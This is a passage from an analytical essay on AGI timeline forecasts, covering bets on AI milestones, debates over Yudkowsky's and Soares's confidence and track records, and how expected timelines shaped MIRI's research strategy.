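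### Can a pessimist gain by being paid first?

Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay in advance, so that the pessimist can enjoy the money while there is still time. This works for $100, but with larger sums the optimist will reasonably worry that someone who expects to die soon may have no money left for the repayment. Making the pessimist set the repayment aside would address that worry, but it would also remove the benefit of being paid early. A pessimist who receives $100 and has to lock away $200 would have more to spend by refusing the bet.

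Colbourn faced this objection over an earlier wager. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a 2024 bet in which the other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. One commenter told him that he would do better to donate his own money now than to lock up twice as much to raise the same amount. Even without locking it up, he would be paying about 20% a year above inflation. Somebody with property or good credit can usually borrow for much less, and wouldn't have to repay that loan either if the world ended.

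A pessimist's refusal to bet on doom is poor evidence about what they believe. Caplan argued that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he had never met one who said they were. But someone who sees a 30% chance of doom by 2030 also sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

### The April 2022 offer

People who expect AI to end the world can still collect on a bet about earlier milestones. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed one in April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in response to somebody who had given more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones, including IMO gold, a $1 billion training run, high scores on three benchmarks, and a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher as fast as a person. They offered to bet up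 to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Nobody from MIRI took the offer. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett later called it a really bad bet, even for people with medium or long timelines, because he hadn't checked how easy some of the benchmarks were.

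One reader was surprised that so few people had accepted, and wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them. MIRI's staff could have had other reasons to decline. To expect a profit from the 2030 version, a person needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two of the milestones would happen. Helm-Burger was tying up $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of less than 4% a year. Yudkowsky had given IMO gold only a 16% chance, and his account of how AI could end the world doesn't require a robot that can handle dishes. Several commenters also pointed out that an AI could become dangerous through software alone while driving and housework remained unsolved.

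On the other hand, the even-odds version turned out to be an almost certain win for anyone who expected rapid progress on benchmarks and had looked at the questions. Yudkowsky had complained the previous autumn that people underestimated such progress, and this bet gave him a chance to profit from that without waiting to see whether AI would destroy the world. He may not have thought $500 was worth the trouble.

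Barnett's forecasts show how little a bet like this can settle about AGI. By the time he conceded, his median for AI that could do very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, still later than the date Yudkowsky hinted at in 2021.

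## How firm were these expectations, and what rested on them?

Yudkowsky and Soares were much surer that AGI would be hard to survive than about when it would arrive. Yudkowsky declined to name a year and didn't expect his sense of timing to be very good. Soares gave a number but called it quick and dirty. Their expectations still affected what MIRI worked on, because they thought alignment research was slow and doubted it would finish in time.

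### What they said about their own confidence

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that if he turned his intuitions into probabilities and relied on those, they would be worse than the intuitions. He also thought AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health, and worried that others had weaker defences than he did.

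He didn't think this excused him from having a forecast. Anyone who plans for the future acts as though some years are more likely than others, so he accepted that he had an implicit median, though he had never tried to work it out. After moving his dates a little later, he still said he might be wrong in either direction.

He was far more confident about what was possible. He said, without adding "very probably", that a skilled builder could make a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. He was much less sure how fast real knowledge accumulates, or how social events might speed or slow it. He compared predicting AGI to predicting a pandemic. People could predict that one would come eventually, but even in October 2019 nobody could have said that it would start the next month.

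He therefore wrote that you need a plan that works with at most two years' warning, unless you know something important about timing that hardly anyone else knows. People who don't watch the signs closely may get less. The advice doesn't depend on a short timeline, because someone who expects AGI around 2060 might not recognise 2058 as the last chance to prepare.

Soares's main hope was that he was wrong about the date. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave a 15% chance that dangerous AI would not arrive by 2070. If it did arrive, his two 95% figures left about a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which adds another eight percentage points. So about two-thirds of his 23% chance of reaching 2070 without this catastrophe came from the possibility that dangerous AI would not have arrived by then.

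### Does doubt about a short timeline make it longer?

Near the end of Yudkowsky's essay, a character called Humbali argues that the possibility of being wrong should, alone, move Eliezer's median later, towards Open Philanthropy's 2050. Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy itself didn't argue this way, but he had recently met somebody in the effective altruism movement who seemed offended that he hadn't adjusted his view towards Open Philanthropy's forecast.

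Humbali's argument uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability. If each outcome has probability *p*, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Humbali reasons in three steps:

1. Someone with a median well before 2050 packs more probability into each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does, so their forecast has lower entropy and is more confident.
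2. Anyone who might be wrong should be less confident, so they should move towards a forecast with higher entropy.
3. Higher entropy means spreading the probability over more years, which pushes the median later.

Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. He suggests that somebody might arrive at it by reasoning that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so perhaps they will take about as long again. This forecast is extremely spread out, so by Humbali's reasoning it should count as very humble. But it implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years.

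The exact probability depends on how the chance of AGI changes over time. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of no AGI in 1,000 years is 0.5^(1,000/50,000), or 98.6%. If the chance falls as time passes without AGI, in line with the "as long again" reasoning, the probability is 50,000/51,000, or 98.0%. Humbali has to admit that either forecast would be overconfident.

He then falls back on the claim that a median about thirty years away reflects as much uncertainty as anyone can reasonably have. An earlier median would imply that AGI will probably come within thirty years, and a later one that it probably won't, and he thinks both are overconfident. But the same argument would work for a median twenty or sixty years away, so it gives no reason to treat the thirty years he started with as neutral.

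The third step also fails without such an extreme example. One commenter on the essay pointed out that moving probability from the years around 2050 to earlier years can raise a forecast's entropy. These two invented forecasts show how:

| AGI arrives in the | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 5% | 25% |
| 2030s | 15% | 25% |
| 2040s | 50% | 20% |
| 2050s | 20% | 20% |
| 2060s | 10% | 10% |

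The second forecast is less certain than the first, with an entropy of 2.26 bits compared with 1.92. Its median is the start of 2040, about six years earlier.

The most uncertain forecast also depends on how you divide up the future. If you give every year from now to the year 3000 or so the same probability, the median is about 500 years away. If you give the same probability to each doubling of the wait, from one year up to 1,024, the median is only 32 years away. Neither choice represents pure ignorance better than the other.

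Adele Lopez and another reader answered more simply that a probability distribution already includes your doubts, so repeating that you might be wrong shouldn't change it. For a doubt to change it, something has to draw your attention to one you left out. If you then find a mistake in one of your reasons, you should go back to what you would have believed without that reason.

This gives Humbali a better argument than the one he makes. MIRI's staff had moved their dates earlier partly because of AlphaGo, so anyone there who began to doubt that AlphaGo meant so much should have moved them later again. Likewise, someone who had moved their dates later because a promising technique failed should move them earlier if they learn that it worked after all.

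### Whose forecasts should count?

Humbali's second argument is that if other informed people expect AGI later, Yudkowsky should move his estimate at least a little towards theirs. The 50,000-year example doesn't apply to this argument.

Yudkowsky asks which people Humbali means. He could poll people in the street, or everyone on Earth, and he notes that Open Philanthropy hasn't always existed. He thinks Humbali wants him to defer to the people Humbali happens to spend time with. He says he recognised AGI's importance as a teenager, years before most of the people now arguing with him, and doesn't regard them as his equals on the subject. He tells them "your existence alone is not an argument unto me," but he would listen to their arguments.

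He is right that it matters whom you trust. Trusting Cotra would have moved someone's date later, while trusting Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, might have moved it earlier. But this is a reason to choose carefully, not to ignore everyone. When people have thought hard about a question and have information or skills you lack, their conclusion is evidence even if you can't follow every step.

The change needn't be large. Suppose Yudkowsky gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If he treated AGI and transformative AI as the same thing and gave a quarter of the weight to Cotra's forecast of about 27% by the same year, his probability would fall to 44%. He would still have short timelines, but he could no longer claim that her report hadn't influenced him "in the slightest".

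In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky described Cotra's method as the biggest input to his timelines that didn't depend on trusting somebody. He could therefore give weight to other people's judgment while keeping track of how much of his forecast came from it. Yudkowsky's refusal to do the same was reasonable only if his judgment about timing was much better than theirs, and he had published very little that would let anybody check.

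### Can timing be unpredictable and other dates too late?

Yudkowsky wrote that people almost never get the timing of a new invention right until it is about two years away. He also said that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late. These claims are consistent, because someone can know that a date is too late without knowing the right one.

Yudkowsky never set out the model behind his belief, so it is unclear how he knew. In the essay, Eliezer says that anyone with a good enough model to produce the year 2050 ought to be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks why this doesn't apply to Eliezer, since he must have a median too.

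Eliezer answers that a wise person admits such probabilities are intuitive and probably not very good. That is consistent, but it weakens his criticism. If he didn't expect his intuitions about timing to be good, that includes his intuition that 2050 was too late.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky couldn't say that a forecasting method never works without comparing it to what people would use instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a critic can explain why a method fails without offering a complete replacement, and that good forecasters often can't describe everything they do. Habryka's point is fair for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the 2050 figure. But a person deciding whether to start a fifteen-year research project still needs some estimate, and Yudkowsky gave them little to replace the one he wanted them to reject.

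### The 2022 criticism of his record

In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for moving their predicted dates for AI earlier. He wrote on Twitter that they "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and that he had made the same change years before. The principle behind his criticism is sound. If you know that next year you will predict an earlier date for AGI, you should predict an earlier date now.

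In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps predicting trouble without saying when, then takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs forecasts made in advance, with probabilities, about events clear enough for everyone to agree on whether they happened, and enough of these forecasts to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had not met these conditions himself, Jotto999 argued, but had criticised people who had.

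Jotto999 also rejected Yudkowsky's reasons for not naming years. Research on forecasting suggests that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and someone who never tests their intuitions can't know whether those intuitions are any good. Jotto999 doubted that leaving out the date protected people's mental health, since Yudkowsky had been telling them for years that they were doomed.

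Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the Metaculus date moved earlier by about five years, he had asked what the forecast would look like in three more years, implying that it would move again. Within a month, the date had moved earlier by about the same amount.

Eli Tyre answered that the ambiguity of such remarks was the whole problem. If Metaculus hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. Another commenter, artifex, thought almost any Metaculus user would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years, because the forecast jumped around so much. On Metaculus's question about general AI, the predicted date went from June 2036 at one point that July to July 2043 in September, then to March 2038 some time later. The seven-year delay between July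 and September shows that the forecast's direction wasn't as predictable as Yudkowsky said.

One of the forecasters he had mocked, David Johnston, explained that he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could both handle language and play games. The question required such a system, and Johnston had thought it might come late because nobody would bother to combine the two abilities, even once they could. He learned something from Gato about what laboratories would choose to build, which is a good reason to change a forecast even if you already expected AI to improve quickly.

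Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved earlier, since Gato mostly combined components that researchers had already published. But he said Yudkowsky had almost no record, and thought the tweets served Yudkowsky's ego more than they helped anyone else.

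Another defender, adamShimi, argued that Yudkowsky didn't have enough information for a precise forecast, and that giving one would be like calling one of an equation's many solutions "the" solution. Jotto999 replied that someone who is very unsure can give a very wide range. Soares had done almost that. He gave a probability for 2070 and said little about the years before it, and anyone will be able to score his forecast by then.

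Yudkowsky had sometimes cited his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson as evidence of his judgment. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall, especially on timing. Hanson had expected human-level AI to take centuries, partly because of his survey of experts. Melanie Mitchell, for example, had told him that research on human-like analogies had covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years. Christiano gave OpenAI's model ten of the letter puzzles from her research, and it got only one wrong.

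But Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked worse on another central question, whether a small team could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Habryka answered that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2. When GPT-4 came out, another commenter counted 290 contributors listed, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. That disagreement was about how AI would take off, so it isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view of when AGI would arrive.

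In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence and to overrate his own technical ideas. His clearest examples were Yudkowsky's early predictions about nanotechnology and AGI. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute had also promised that its new programming language, Flare, would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

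Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Defenders answered that the two clearest failures dated from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, and that he had disowned nearly everything he wrote at that age. Garfinkel thought this defence was weaker than it seemed. Most people write foolish things when they're young, but he could think of few who had concluded that a technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade and then helped to found an organisation to deal with it. That belief also closely resembled Yudkowsky's later one.

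He later conceded that he hadn't done enough to show how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. An alignment researcher had told him that thinkers who open up a new subject always make some bad predictions, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". By this argument, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously, even if his exact probabilities deserve less trust. That's a good defence of reading him, but it doesn't justify relying on the forecast of "well before 2050".

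Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with these mistakes. This was too strong, because the 2021 essay discusses his early AGI dates, though he included them reluctantly after Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, raised them while reading a draft. Yudkowsky gave his younger self credit for making predictions specific enough that he could notice they were wrong, instead of giving a range too wide to be contradicted. He declined to name a year in 2021, which made his new forecast harder to check in the same way.

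A later reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed with its main point but thought it focused too much on one man. Very few people in the field had a scored forecasting record of any length. This makes the criticism less personal, but it also means readers can't check most of the other confident dates either.

### What MIRI gave up because of time

MIRI's research is better evidence of how firm these expectations were than Yudkowsky's bets, which are a poor guide because of their unusual terms.

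After the September 2021 chat came out, a MIRI employee outside the research team described the organisation's choices. The employee said that the move towards earlier dates in late 2016 and early 2017 had made Yudkowsky, Soares and probably some other researchers less hopeful about agent foundations, MIRI's published mathematical research on agents, because it would be hard to finish by 2035. They put their own time into the newer, unpublished programme that Benya Fallenstein had started, and MIRI tried to hire more people for it. By early 2021 they had decided that this was also too slow.

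Scott Garrabrant and others continued MIRI's agent foundations research. The employee said Yudkowsky and Soares wanted them to, partly because there was still a good chance that AGI was more than twenty years away. MIRI later reported in a strategy update that the team had stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, but that nobody had tried to expand it. MIRI's leaders believed in short timelines firmly enough to change their own work, but if they had been certain of AGI within ten years, they would have had little reason to keep a team whose research would be useful only if AGI took longer.

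The constant yearly rates that fit Soares's and Carlsmith's probabilities give a rough idea of how much the date mattered. They imply these chances of finishing a project begun in 2021 before AGI arrives:

| Length of project | At Soares's rate | At Carlsmith's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 68% | 81% |
| 20 years | 46% | 65% |
| 40 years | 21% | 42% |

Even at Soares's rate, a twenty-year project has nearly an even chance of finishing in time. At Carlsmith's rate, its chance is only about 1.4 times as high. That difference could reasonably decide between two equally promising projects, but it couldn't justify dropping a clearly better one. So MIRI's leaders must also have doubted that agent foundations would succeed in twenty years, or thought the newer research was promising enough to be worth the risk.

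Soares's technical objections also depended partly on timelines. Some researchers hoped to build AI systems that defer to people in a deep and lasting way. Soares doubted that humanity could manage this "in the relevant timeframes", because it would take a mastery of AI's inner workings that nobody was close to having. This is a weaker objection than saying it can't be done, so someone who expected AGI in 2090 could agree with him about the difficulty and still think the work was worth pursuing.

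### Brain emulation and human enhancement

The slowest routes to safety, such as brain emulation or using genetics to produce far more intelligent people, would rely on the emulated or enhanced people to solve alignment.

In 2021 Soares explained that the AI systems that worried him were something like alien minds, which excluded brain emulations and genetically engineered geniuses. Carlsmith replied that either of those could be dangerous too, since a copied or enhanced person might also want power. They were arguing about definitions, and we can't learn from this exchange how long Soares thought either route would take.

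A guest in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* also brought up genetics, suggesting that public fear might delay AI, as it had probably delayed the genetic modification of people by much more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this was a bad example to copy because public hostility had blocked even the good uses of the technology and driven the research into other countries. He thought fear of AI might help officials who wanted their own government to build AGI first.

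When he and Soares endorsed enhancement in MIRI's later strategy update, they had not found that it would be quick. By then they had less hope of a technical solution, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than he and Soares had expected. MIRI therefore began to campaign for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people.

Commenters on the update saw how much the plan depended on that agreement. One wrote that brain emulation seemed many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. The same commenter added that breeding for intelligence could take a century or two, and that the resulting people would still think about a million times more slowly than machines. Another thought researchers should start on emulation immediately, because a halt might not last long and an established field could make better use of it.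 Both assumed that enhancement couldn't outpace AI unless someone slowed AI down.

### Would twenty more years have changed their conclusions?

If AGI were twenty years further away than Yudkowsky and Soares thought, some of their conclusions would hardly change. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act, and for secrecy in laboratories, depends on how soon a second group builds AGI after the first, and that gap could be just as short in 2060 as in 2040.

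This is also why he saw little value in a two-year delay. When a guest proposed creating one through public fear, he asked what it would be for, "if we all die at the end?" He didn't think anybody could align a powerful system in two years, and a frightened public might stop the project that could use a breakthrough if one came. He still saw some value in extra time, writing that it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and that even a miraculous breakthrough in alignment would take time to put into practice.

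Given how he described the problem, twenty years is long enough to matter. Agent foundations would have had time to produce results, and some kinds of human enhancement might have become possible. But in 2021 he couldn't see how to slow down a laboratory's competitors for more than a couple of years, even in the best plausible case, so a delay of decades didn't seem possible.

Soares gave more direct evidence that his pessimism depended on the date. He told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Assuming a constant yearly rate, making all his dates twenty years later lowers the chance of dangerous AI by 2070 from 85% to about 68%. If his other two numbers stayed at 95%, the chance of catastrophe by then would fall only from 77% to 61%, and much of the remaining danger would come later. But his remark to Carlsmith implies that those two numbers would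 fall too. His near-certainty that AGI would be a catastrophe therefore rested partly on his belief that people would have little time to prepare.

However, we can't infer from his answer how much twenty years of enforced delay would help. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, the most likely explanation may be that it needed ideas nobody had in 2021, and people who had worked them out might understand the resulting system much better. A treaty that stopped laboratories in 2030 would give alignment researchers the same number of years, but the laboratories might already know how to build a system that nobody understood, and the treaty would have to hold them back the whole time.
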